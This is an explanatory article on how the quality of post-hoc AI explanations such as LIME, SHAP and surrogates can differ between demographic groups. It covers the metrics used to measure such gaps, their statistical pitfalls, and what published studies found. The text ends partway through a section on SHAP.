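# Unequal quality of AI explanations across user groups and demographic subgroups

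## What post-hoc explanations are and who depends on them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why an AI model produced a certain output, generated by a separate method after the model has been trained. Lenders, hospitals and employers use these explanations to find out what drives the predictions of the black-box models they rely on, whose workings they cannot read directly. The quality of the explanations can differ between groups of people. A method may match the model's behavior closely for decisions about men but only loosely for decisions about women. Or it may be accurate for everybody but help only readers who know some statistics. Either can happen even when the model's decisions are equally good for all groups.

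In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. One applicant wanted to repay over 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants, and had between 0 and 200 marks in a checking account. The model estimated a 70% probability of bad credit risk. This was above the researchers' 25% cut-off for refusal, so the model rejected the application.

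A feature attribution explains the refusal by giving each entry on the form a score. Here the length of the loan got a high score because it raised the predicted risk most, the checking account got a lower one, and the credit history got a score of the opposite sign because it lowered the risk. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, that imitates the forest and that a person can read in its place. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have turned the refusal into an approval, perhaps a shorter loan together with more money in the checking account. A narrative explanation puts the reasons into prose. Here the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the attribution into a letter, which called the length of the loan "the most influential factor working against your application".

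### How the methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produces its attribution using a surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, so it can use only the model's inputs and outputs. It first makes thousands of altered copies of the case. It deletes random words from a text, greys out random patches of an image, or changes some of the entries in a loan application. It then runs the black-box model on every copy and records the predictions.

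LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the real application, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. With σ at 1, a copy at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 gets only 0.02. LIME then fits a linear formula to the weighted copies, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of weight × (model's prediction − formula's prediction)², while allowing only a handful of features so that a person can understand the formula. For a forest of 1,000 trees and 5,000 copies, the whole procedure took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop.

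The weakness of this method is that it uses a straight line to approximate the model. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that if the model's behaviour bends sharply even close to the case being explained, there may be no linear formula that describes it properly. The resulting error varies in practice but isn't negligible. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) replaced the line with a curve made of joined segments and cut the approximation's error by 32% on average over five datasets.

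Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together, and applied it to features. Their method, SHAP, starts from a base value, the prediction one would make knowing nothing about the applicant. It then reveals the features one at a time and notes how far each moves the prediction. The order matters. Suppose the risk jumps by 0.4 only when a loan is long and the account is nearly empty, and start from a short loan and a full account. Change the length first and nothing happens; the account then gets credit for the entire jump. Change the account first and the credit goes to the length. SHAP averages over all orders, which gives 0.2 to each. In general the score of feature i among M features is

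φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over the sets of other features, f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. In a linear model with independent features the sum shrinks to the coefficient times the distance from the average. If every month added 0.01 to the risk and the average loan ran for 20 months, a 48-month loan would score 0.01 × 28 = 0.28. The scores and the base value always add up to the prediction, something LIME does not guarantee.

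Gradient methods need a model, typically a neural network, whose output changes smoothly enough to have a slope. The slope (gradient) for a feature is how much the prediction changes per tiny change in that feature, like a coefficient in a linear formula. It can mislead badly when the prediction levels off. If the predicted risk rises with the length of the loan up to 36 months and is flat from there on, the slope at 48 months is zero, so loan length gets no score even if it was the reason the application was rejected. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) fixed this with integrated gradients, which add up the slopes along a straight path from a neutral baseline input to the actual one. These scores also account for the full difference between the predictions for the two inputs.

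Attributions that add up correctly can still divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, where both inputs start at 0 and one ends at 1 and the other at 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that ends at 1, while SHAP, which averages over orders, splits it evenly. The researchers admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. So there is not always one correct attribution to use as a standard for judging whether a group, or anyone else, received a worse one.

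LIME's surrogate approximates the black-box model only near one application, while a global surrogate does so everywhere. For instance, the method in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) extracts a decision tree with 31 nodes, which is small enough to read in one sitting. A global surrogate is less accurate, as *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates with a straight line that can follow a winding boundary between approvals and refusals over a short stretch but not over its whole length. A global surrogate has to cover the entire population with only a few branches, and it will fit some parts of the population better than others.

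Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed a model's decision, without describing the model's inner workings. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed statements such as "You were refused the loan because your income was £30,000; with £45,000, you would have had it." Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that leads to the better result, but they thought that several different options would often serve a person better, since some things are easier to change than others.

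### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with those of the black-box model. Faithfulness is whether the reasons in an explanation are the ones the model actually used or, for a narrative, whether the text matches the attribution it translates. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, a model might refuse loans solely because they are longer than 36 months, and among ten applicants, the four it refuses might also be the only four without savings. A surrogate that refuses people without savings agrees with the model on all ten applicants but gives the wrong reason. A surrogate that refuses loans longer than 24 months correctly identifies loan length as the reason, but it also refuses loans between 24 and 36 months, which the model accepts.

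| Applicants | Length of loan | Savings | Model | Savings surrogate | Length surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 36 months | none | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 3 | 25 to 36 months | some | approve | approve | refuse |
| 3 | up to 24 months | some | approve | approve | approve |

The savings surrogate has perfect fidelity because it matches the model's decisions for all ten applicants, but the reason it gives is false. An applicant who started saving because of this explanation would be refused again. The length surrogate is based on the true reason, but its predictions differ from the model's decisions for three of the ten applicants.

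Researchers have mostly checked whether surrogates' outputs agree with the model's. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 papers that proposed ways to evaluate explanations. For surrogates, they list 34 works that compare outputs and three that compare the reasoning behind them. Feature attributions have been tested more thoroughly, with 75 works that alter the features an attribution ranks high or low and observe whether the prediction changes accordingly. Even agreement with the model's outputs is not guaranteed. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports false-positive rates for predictions made from LIME explanations alone on three lending datasets. The rate would be zero if the explanations agreed with the model, but it was 3.33% on one dataset, 15.71% on German Credit and 19.78% on the third.

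Researchers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently, which matters for anyone comparing studies. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" interchangeably. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses "external" fidelity for how well an explanation matches the model's predictions and "internal" fidelity for how well it matches the model's reasoning. Some authors write "fidelity" when they test only whether an explanation picks out the right features, which is faithfulness.

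An explanation can have both properties even when the model it describes is bad. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that imitated a neural network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a plain linear model trained on the data.

### People explained and people reading

The phrase "unequal explanations" can refer to two problems. The first is that explanations may be worse for decisions about some people. For example, LIME's formula may agree with the lender's model less often around women's applications than around men's. A researcher can measure this by comparing the formula with the model, without showing anyone an explanation. The second is that the same explanation, however accurate, may be less useful to some of the people who read it. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and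 Sheppard (2026) argue that equal attributions do not guarantee an equal ability to understand and act on them, and that no existing metric measures that ability.

The reader's job determines what makes an explanation useful. A reviewer, such as a loan officer assessing an application or a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis, must decide whether to follow the model's output on one case, and so needs to know whether that prediction rests on sensible grounds.

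An auditor judges the model over many cases, before or after an organisation puts it to use. Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar distinction between trusting a prediction and trusting a model, and one of their examples shows how explanations can help an auditor. A classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy on data held back from training. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have approved it, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject.

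The people a model makes decisions about also depend on explanations. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for such explanations: understanding the decision, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change to get a different result. The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems, including credit scoring. A table of attributions probably doesn't meet that standard for most applicants. As Van den Bulck and colleagues point out, nobody can expect a loan applicant to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means, so developers have begun to let language models write the explanation.

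### An unfair model or an unequal explanation

Explanations can also differ between groups because the model treats the groups differently, in which case the difference is not a defect in the explanations. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who are identical except for a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt heavily against one and income strongly in favour of the other. Accurate explanations of the two decisions should differ, so that an auditor can detect the unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard classify this case as unfairness of explanations, which seems unhelpful, since the unfairness is in the model and a better explanation would only show it more clearly.

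*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital where a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant details, such as the hospital's name and the patient's postcode, for both men and women. The explanations for male patients reveal this, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for female patients wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and repeat its errors. The model is equally bad for both sexes, but women are worse off because of the explanations.

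A model can be unfair while its explanations are also less accurate for one group, and the inaccurate explanations can hide the unfairness. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* with a model that labels members of one group unhealthy more readily than members of another, and a linear surrogate that fits only one of the groups well. The surrogate looks fairer than the model it imitates. They therefore judge a surrogate by how well it copies the model for each group, whether or not the model is fair.

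These two 2022 papers, written concurrently, were the first systematic studies of the question, and both found differences between groups. Popoola and Sheppard credit a 2020 paper by Begley and colleagues with documenting poorer explanations for minorities. Dai and colleagues describe it as an extension of SHAP for explaining a model's unfairness, which would make it a study of a different problem. Both 2022 studies dealt with attributions and surrogates. Later work turned to language models, and Van den Bulck and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared narrative explanations between social groups. They set aside any inequality in the attributions and asked whether the language model adds further inequality when it puts the numbers into words.

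## How differences in explanation quality between groups are measured

The most direct way to compare groups is to compute a surrogate's fidelity for each group separately. Balagopalan and colleagues define fidelity over N people as

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

where B(xᵢ) is the black-box model's output for person i, E(xᵢ) is the surrogate's output, and L scores how well the two agree. If L is 1 when the decisions match and 0 when they don't, fidelity is simply the percentage of people for whom the surrogate reproduces the model's decision. With LIME, E is a different formula for each person, but the average works the same way.

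### Gap from average and gap between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues turn these percentages into two summary figures. The maximum gap from average shows how far the worst-off group falls below the overall figure:

maximum over groups j of (F − Fⱼ)

where F is the fidelity for everybody and Fⱼ the fidelity for group j. The mean gap between groups ignores the overall figure and averages the differences over all pairs of groups:

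[2 / (G(G − 1))] × Σ over pairs of |Fⱼ − Fₖ|

where G is the number of groups and G(G − 1)/2 the number of pairs.

If a surrogate has 95% fidelity for a group of 9,000 people and 80% for a group of 1,000, the average across all 10,000 people is 93.5%. The gap from average is then 13.5 points, and the gap between groups is 15. If the larger group had the 80% fidelity instead, the gap between groups would still be 15 points, but the gap from average would fall to 1.5.

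| People at 95% fidelity | People at 80% fidelity | Average | Gap from average | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 93.5% | 13.5 points | 15 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 87.5% | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 81.5% | 1.5 points | 15 points |

This follows from how the average is calculated. If the better-explained of two groups has fidelity A and makes up a share p of the population, and the other group has fidelity B, the average is pA + (1 − p)B. Subtracting B leaves p(A − B), so the gap from average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-explained group's share. The gap from average therefore understates the harm when a majority gets the worse explanations. In the bottom row of the table, the surrogate misrepresents the model for 1,800 people in the worse-off group, compared with 200 in the top row, yet the gap from average is one-ninth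 as large.

The two gaps also differ in real data. Balagopalan and colleagues divided Adult, a census dataset of incomes, by sex. LIME explanations of a neural network had a gap from average of 6.9 points and a gap between groups of 20.6 points. The first gap is a third of the second, which means that the better-explained sex made up a third of the test data.

With more than two groups, the mean gap between groups can look too small. If one of five groups trails the other four by 15 points and those four are equal, only four of the ten pairs differ, so the mean gap is 6 points. The gap from average would be close to 15 points if the trailing group were small. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs each group's fidelity and size to interpret them.

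The measured gap also depends on the choice of L. Besides simple agreement, Balagopalan and colleagues use AUROC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random person with a positive prediction from the model above a random person with a negative one. In one of their experiments on intensive-care records, the model predicted death for about 3% of patients, so a surrogate that predicted survival for everybody would have agreed with it about 97% of the time. Gaps in agreement in that experiment were at most 0.6 points, while gaps in AUROC reached 6.6. They also use the mean error, which is a poor measure of quality because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but is useful for checking whether a surrogate hides discrimination.

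### Measures for feature attributions

Many attributions are just lists of scores, with no yes-or-no output to compare with the model's. Dai and colleagues compute five other measures for every person and compare the group averages.

Ground-truth fidelity works only for models whose true feature weights are known, such as logistic regression:

ground-truth fidelity = |top(k, w) ∩ top(k, ω)| / k

Here w is the explanation's list of scores, ω is the model's list of weights, and top(k, ·) picks the k largest entries. Dai and colleagues set k to 5, so an explanation that includes four of the model's top five features scores 0.8.

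Ground-truth fidelity can mark a correct explanation as wrong. In a linear model, SHAP's scores depend on how far each feature's value is from its average, so an applicant whose loan has exactly the average length gets a score of zero for length, even if length has the largest coefficient. The zero is correct because length did not move this applicant's prediction away from the average, but ground-truth fidelity counts it as an error. If such applicants are more common in one group, that group will seem to get worse explanations from SHAP when it does not.

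For neural networks, which have no such list of weights, Dai and colleagues use prediction-gap fidelity:

prediction-gap fidelity = average of |h(x) − h(x̃)|

where h is the model's predicted probability and x̃ is a copy of the person's record with random noise added to every feature outside the top k. If the explanation has found the features that matter, noise in the others should hardly move the prediction. They average over 1,000 noisy copies. If the predicted risk moves from 70% to 71% on average, the score is 0.01, and if it moves to 55% the score is 0.15. So despite the name, a higher number means a worse explanation.

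But a high number doesn't always mean the method failed. If the model relies on ten features for women and three for men, a list of five features will leave out half of those it uses for women, however accurate the method.

Instability is how much the scores change when the input changes slightly:

instability = average of Σ |wⱼ − w̃ⱼ|

where w̃ is the explanation for a copy with noise in all its features. If the scores for three features go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the instability is 0.2. Inconsistency has the same formula, but the input stays exactly the same and only the random seed changes. LIME's random copies, for example, differ from run to run, so the same applicant can get different reasons on Monday and Tuesday. Dai and colleagues used five repetitions for both measures, far fewer than for the prediction gap.

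Complexity is the number of features whose score exceeds a threshold t, which they set to 0.01:

complexity = number of features with wⱼ > t

As written, the formula leaves out strongly negative scores, such as the score for a credit history that lowers an applicant's risk. An auditor would probably want to count those too.

Explanations may legitimately be more complex for one group than for another. Dai and colleagues point out that the model may rely on more features for that group, or draw a more complicated boundary between approvals and refusals. Longer explanations take more effort to read, but shortening them to match the other group's would leave out some of the model's actual reasons and so reduce fidelity.

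### Measures for text

For models that classify text, an explanation usually picks out the words that led to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of faithfulness that later studies have adopted widely. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the chosen words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

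sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the model is 90% confident. Without the chosen words its confidence drops to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.5. Higher is better, because removing the right words should lower confidence. With only the chosen words its confidence is 85%, so sufficiency is 0.05. Lower is better here, because the right words should be enough on their own. Some papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), flip the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. When an explanation scores every word instead of choosing a few, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results.

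Both measures depend on the model as well as the explanation. For example, a two-way classifier that falls back to 50% when it has no evidence might be 99% confident about texts by men and 60% confident about texts by women. Removing every useful word would then lower the probability by 0.49 for men but only 0.10 for women, so perfect explanations would score about five times higher for men. DeYoung and colleagues report results for random word scores as a baseline. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores. A comparison between groups would need a separate baseline for each group.

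### Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity

The measures so far describe explanations one at a time, and the comparison between groups comes afterwards. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, combine both steps in a metric called Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity. It takes the average of the SHAP and LIME scores for a person, then makes altered copies of that person's record by adding noise and replacing some features with a baseline value such as the dataset's mean. It explains each copy in the same way and adds up the absolute changes in the scores to get a distance Δ. The stability score is

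S = 1 / (1 + Δ)

averaged over the copies. Identical explanations give 1, and a distance of 0.25 gives 0.8. The metric then averages S within each group. For two groups, GESD is the absolute difference between these averages. For more than two it is their variance, the mean squared distance from the overall mean.

The switch from difference to variance puts GESD values on different scales. Two groups with stabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 have a GESD of 0.2. Adding a third group at 0.8 lowers the GESD to about 0.009, although the worst-off group's stability is still 0.6. So a GESD for sex can't be compared directly with a GESD for five racial groups.

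GESD also measures only stability. A method that gave every applicant the same invented reasons would be perfectly stable for all groups and have a GESD of zero. Popoola and Sheppard computed it on samples of 100 people, because some of their datasets had fewer than 1,000 examples. A group that makes up a tenth of the data would contribute about ten people to such a sample.

### Inputs the model has never seen

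Most of these measures track how the prediction changes when the input is altered. The altered inputs are often unlike anything in the training data. Noise can turn a yes-or-no entry into 0.93, and no one would write a review with half its words missing. The prediction may then change because the input is strange, not because the missing words mattered.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tests a wrapper that detects when a model's input has been cut down and changes the output only in those cases. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's performance on the task. No ordinary lender would build such a wrapper, but the experiment shows that a high score can come entirely from how the model treats cut-down inputs.

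*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency to reduce the problem. These blank out part of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, in proportion to the word's importance score, instead of deleting words. On a dataset of sentences about gender stereotypes, 71.5% of runs showed a significant gap between male and female sentences with the ordinary measures, compared with under 20% with the soft ones.

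For tabular data, the choice of replacement value can by itself create a gap between groups. Suppose 90% of people earn $52,000 and a minority of 10% earn $32,000, so the average income is $50,000. Replacing income with this average changes a typical majority record by $2,000 and a typical minority record by $18,000, so the minority's explanations will probably change more and look less stable.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), which presents a variant of GESD for finer groups, found the same disparity whether features were replaced with zero, the mean or the median. However, the amount of noise mattered a lot. On Adult, the disparity rose from 0.001 to 0.006 as the noise scale increased from 0.01 to 0.5. The paper recommends small perturbations because large ones move the record to a region where the explanation ought to be different.

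### Gaps that arise by chance

Absolute gaps are never negative, so averaging them doesn't cancel out random errors. Those errors produce an apparent disparity even where none exists.

Suppose a surrogate's true fidelity is 90% for everyone, and a researcher tests it on 100 people from one group and 1,000 from another. The variance of a measured percentage is 0.9 × 0.1 / n, which is 0.0009 for the small group and 0.00009 for the large one. The difference between the two measured percentages therefore has a standard deviation of √0.00099, or 3.1 points. The gap is the absolute value of this difference. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so chance alone gives an expected gap of about 2.5 points. The gap will exceed 6 points one time in twenty. Testing a million people from the large group would only reduce the expected gap to 2.4 points,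 because almost all the noise comes from the small group.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this upward bias for differences in model accuracy. Their results also apply to fidelity, because it too is a percentage of correct matches. They examined six common summaries of group differences, including the largest gap from average, the mean absolute deviation and the variance, and found that all six were biased upward. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, the bias grew as the groups became more numerous and therefore smaller. A researcher who compares 15 age groups with 40 language groups could therefore conclude that language matters more than age even when the true differences are the same.

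For the variance between groups, the size of the bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Researchers can correct for sampling noise by estimating its variance and subtracting it from the observed variance between groups. For example, suppose five groups of 100 people have measured fidelities of 86%, 88%, 90%, 92% and 94%. The variance between them is 10 squared points, a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The average sampling variance is 8.9 squared points. Subtracting it leaves 1.1, a standard deviation of about 1 point, so most of the apparent difference between the groups may be noise.

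Bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recomputes the variance each time, gives badly wrong uncertainty intervals for the estimate if the sampling variance is subtracted only once or not at all. The original sample already contains random error, and each new draw adds another layer. In simulations where all groups truly performed equally, Lum and colleagues found that their 95% intervals contained the true value 0% of the time, with or without the single correction. When both layers were subtracted, the intervals contained the true value over 99% of the time in these simulations, and between 93% and 95% of the time when the groups differed.

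The correction can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset and compared how often it correctly identified high earners across races and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero, so they were consistent with no disparity.

### Shuffling the group labels

Researchers can shuffle the group labels as a more general way to find out how large a gap chance would produce. Each person keeps their explanation and its quality score, but the researcher reassigns the labels "man" and "woman" at random, keeping the group sizes the same. The researcher recomputes the gap, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and compares the real gap with the shuffled ones. In the example with 100 and 1,000 people, the shuffled gaps would average about 2.5 points. A measured gap of 3 points would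 be unremarkable, since about a third of the shuffled gaps would be at least that large.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, show that randomly shuffling people between two groups to test for a difference works for simple percentages but can fail for other measures. Shuffling tests whether the groups are alike in every respect, while researchers usually want to know only whether their averages are equal. In one simulation, a classifier missed 10% of positive cases in each of two groups of 200 people, but one group had about 160 positive cases and the other about 40. Shuffling evened this out to about 100 each, so the gaps in miss rate between the shuffled groups were smaller than those that arise by chance between the original groups. As a result, the test raised a false alarm 12.2% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

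Instability scores are vulnerable to the same error. If they vary twice as much among 100 women as among 1,000 men, with the same average for both, plain shuffling at the 5% level would find a difference that isn't there in about a quarter of studies. DiCiccio and colleagues solve this by dividing each difference by its estimated standard error before comparing it with the shuffled ones. In their simulation, this lowered the false-positive rate to 4.9%.

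A gap can also be real but too small to matter. With thousands of sentences per group, even trivial differences pass a significance test. Dhaini and colleagues therefore report Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and treat 0.2 or more as considerable. A d of 0.2 is still modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, it means that a random member of the better-off group gets a better explanation than a random member of the other group 56% of the time, compared with 50% with no difference.

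### Many tests on few repetitions

Studies often run many comparisons because they combine several datasets, models, explanation methods and measures. Dhaini and colleagues ran 5,040, of which about 250 would be significant at a 5% threshold by chance alone. They found far more, so chance can't explain the overall pattern, but it could explain any single result near the threshold.

The 162 tests by Dai and colleagues are harder to interpret. Each one compares five group averages with five others, from five random divisions of the same dataset. There are 252 ways to divide ten numbers into two sets of five, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would require 0.0003, so no result could have passed, however large the gap. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits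 the expected share of false findings among accepted results. Applied to their published p-values, it leaves no significant results with a limit of 5% and 27 with a limit of 10%. There is therefore decent evidence that some disparities exist, but weak evidence for any particular one.

Repeated runs also don't add new people to the data. If the women in German Credit happen to be unusual, they will be unusual in all five divisions of the data, and the test will count the same chance result five times. Balagopalan and colleagues also used five repetitions, and tested whether their gaps were greater than zero. But absolute gaps are almost always greater than zero. If they ran the test on the gaps as they define them, any five positive values would give p = 1/32, or 0.03, so even gaps that are pure noise would count as significant. The shuffled gap would be a better baseline than zero.

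### Small intersectional groups

An explanation method may be equally stable for women and men, and for Black and white people, but much less stable for Black women. To find such a problem, researchers have to split the data by several protected attributes at once, which quickly makes the groups small. Lum and colleagues note that some combinations of race and gender in the Adult dataset contain fewer than 50 of its almost 49,000 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain just one. Balagopalan and colleagues left out intersectional groups for this reason, which avoids false alarms but leaves the explanations for those groups unchecked.

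MESD, the variant of GESD mentioned above, keeps the small groups and adjusts their scores:

adjusted stability = α × (group's stability) + (1 − α) × (overall stability), with α = n / (n + λ)

where n is the number of people in the group and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. (The metric does this separately for people with positive and negative true outcomes.) With λ at 50, a group of 10 people with a measured stability of 0.65 would move most of the way towards an overall figure of 0.74, to 0.725. A group of 500 would hardly move, to 0.658. Statisticians call this shrinkage. MESD needs it more than most metrics do because it gives the most weight to pairs that include the least stable group, and small groups land at the extremes most often by luck.

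Shrinkage reduces noise, but it would also shrink a real gap. On a dataset about reoffending, Popoola and Sheppard measured a stability of 0.65 for the smallest group and 0.72 to 0.75 for the other three. To justify shrinkage, they attribute the low figure to the small sample. Later in the paper, they cite it as a disparity that MESD detects and ordinary fairness metrics would miss. Either could be true, and finding out which would require data on more people from that group.

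## What tests of explanation methods have found

Balagopalan and colleagues compared the fidelity of explanations on four datasets. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, neither of which received the protected attribute as an input. The models predicted whether people in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000, whether 20,427 law students passed the bar exam, whether patients died during 21,139 stays in intensive care, and whether 6,150 criminal defendants reoffended. The researchers explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates: a shallow decision tree and a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results.

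The table gives the gap between groups for LIME, in percentage points of agreement with the model's decisions.

| Dataset | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | two sexes | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law school | five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care | two sexes | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The Adult gap for the neural network is far too large to be chance. The final comparison used about 4,900 people, a third of them women, so the standard error of a difference in fidelity is at most 1.5 points. The intensive-care gap could easily be chance. With about 2,100 patients, and LIME agreeing with the network for 95% of them, a gap of 1.4 points or more would appear about one time in seven even if the explanations were equally faithful for both sexes. The researchers also ran significance tests, but the sample sizes are a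 better guide because five runs of a quantity that cannot be negative will nearly always come out significant.

It is harder to say how much worse LIME's explanations on Adult are for men, the worse-off sex. For the same network, the gap in AUROC was only 3.0 points, and the decision tree's gap in agreement was only 3.4. The likely reason is the 50% cut-off. LIME imitates the network's probabilities, and a ten-point error can change the decision for somebody at 55% but not for somebody at 5%. The published figures imply that the network predicted a high income for about 25% of men and 9% of women, so more men were probably close to the cut-off. Even a useless surrogate that predicted a low income for everybody would agree with the network for 91% of women and 75% of men, a gap of 16 points. Much of LIME's 20.6-point gap in agreement may therefore reflect how often the network predicts high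 incomes for each sex, rather than the quality of LIME's explanations.

The law-school gap depends on how the researchers trained the network. About 95% of the students passed the bar, and an ordinary network predicted failure for fewer than 1% of all students. To avoid this, the researchers duplicated the records of failing students until both outcomes were equally common. Without this step, LIME's gap was 2.9 points instead of 12.2. The decision tree's AUROC gap was 21.7 points instead of 5.8, but the 21.7 figure is unreliable because it depends on how the tree ranks fewer than about 20 students.

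In their summary, Balagopalan and colleagues report gaps of up to 7% between groups, and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. The 7% is consistent with the largest AUROC gap for LIME, 6.6 points. The 21% is the gap from average in the law-school data, measured by agreement. The 7% figure leaves out a larger difference between groups, 20.6 points on Adult.

The quality of explanations can also differ more between groups than the performance of the model they explain. In the intensive-care data, the logistic regression's AUROC differed by 3.6 points between the sexes, while the fidelity of the decision tree that imitated it differed by 8.1 points. This is a good reason to test explanations separately, but the example is weak because the model predicted death for only about 4% of patients, or some 85 people in the comparison. The 8.1-point gap could be due to chance.

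### Which groups get the worse explanations

Minority groups did not consistently get worse explanations in tests by Balagopalan and colleagues, even though a surrogate has fewer of their cases to learn from. The researchers list the worst-explained group for all 16 combinations of dataset, model and global surrogate. They write that this group is generally not the majority, which is true in nine of the 16, but three of those nine come from the law-school data, where four of the five groups are not the majority. In the three datasets with two groups, the larger group had the worse explanations six times and the smaller group six times.

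Which group got worse explanations depended more on the dataset. In the intensive-care records, the smaller group did worse in all four combinations, while in Adult and the reoffending data, the larger group did worse in three of the four. An auditor who checked only whether the smaller group got worse explanations would have missed half the cases.

### Linear models and neural networks

LIME's gaps were larger for the neural network than for the logistic regression on all four datasets. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that LIME's linear formula suits logistic regression better. Dai and colleagues tested the same idea with more methods and measures and also conclude that disparities are more likely in complex models, though their counts support this only weakly.

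They used the German Credit dataset, another on school students' performance, and the COMPAS data on reoffending. They compared males and females in the first two and racial groups in COMPAS. Besides LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients, they tested MAPLE, which like LIME fits a simple model near each case, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. Of their 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant difference between groups. Chance alone would produce about five, because a test on five values per group gives a false positive about 3% of the time at the usual threshold.

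Significant gaps were most common in prediction-gap fidelity and complexity, with 11 out of 36 comparisons each. Stability differed in five of 36 and consistency in one. Seven of the 11 fidelity gaps were in neural networks and four in logistic regressions. The paper's text puts 80% of the stability gaps in neural networks, but its table of p-values has three there and two in logistic regressions. Over the four measures that apply to both kinds of model, neural networks had only slightly more significant gaps than logistic regressions, 15 versus 13 out of 72 comparisons each.

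The size of the fidelity gaps is somewhat better evidence of a difference between neural networks and linear models. Dai and colleagues found wider gaps for neural networks, even where those gaps were not statistically significant because scores also varied more from run to run. An auditor can therefore reasonably expect larger gaps with neural networks, but can't assume that a linear model will have none.

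Most of the comparisons found no significant difference between the groups, and in 16 of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and method, no measure differed significantly. This is weak evidence of equality, because the German Credit test set contained only 200 applicants and a test with five repetitions can detect only differences that appear in nearly every run.

### Why SHAP looks both perfect and unequal

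The two 2022 studies seem to contradict each other about SHAP. Balagopalan and colleagues found a gap of exactly zero on every dataset. Dai and colleagues found significant gaps in 29.6% of their comparisons for SHAP, the second-highest rate after integrated gradients (33.3%).

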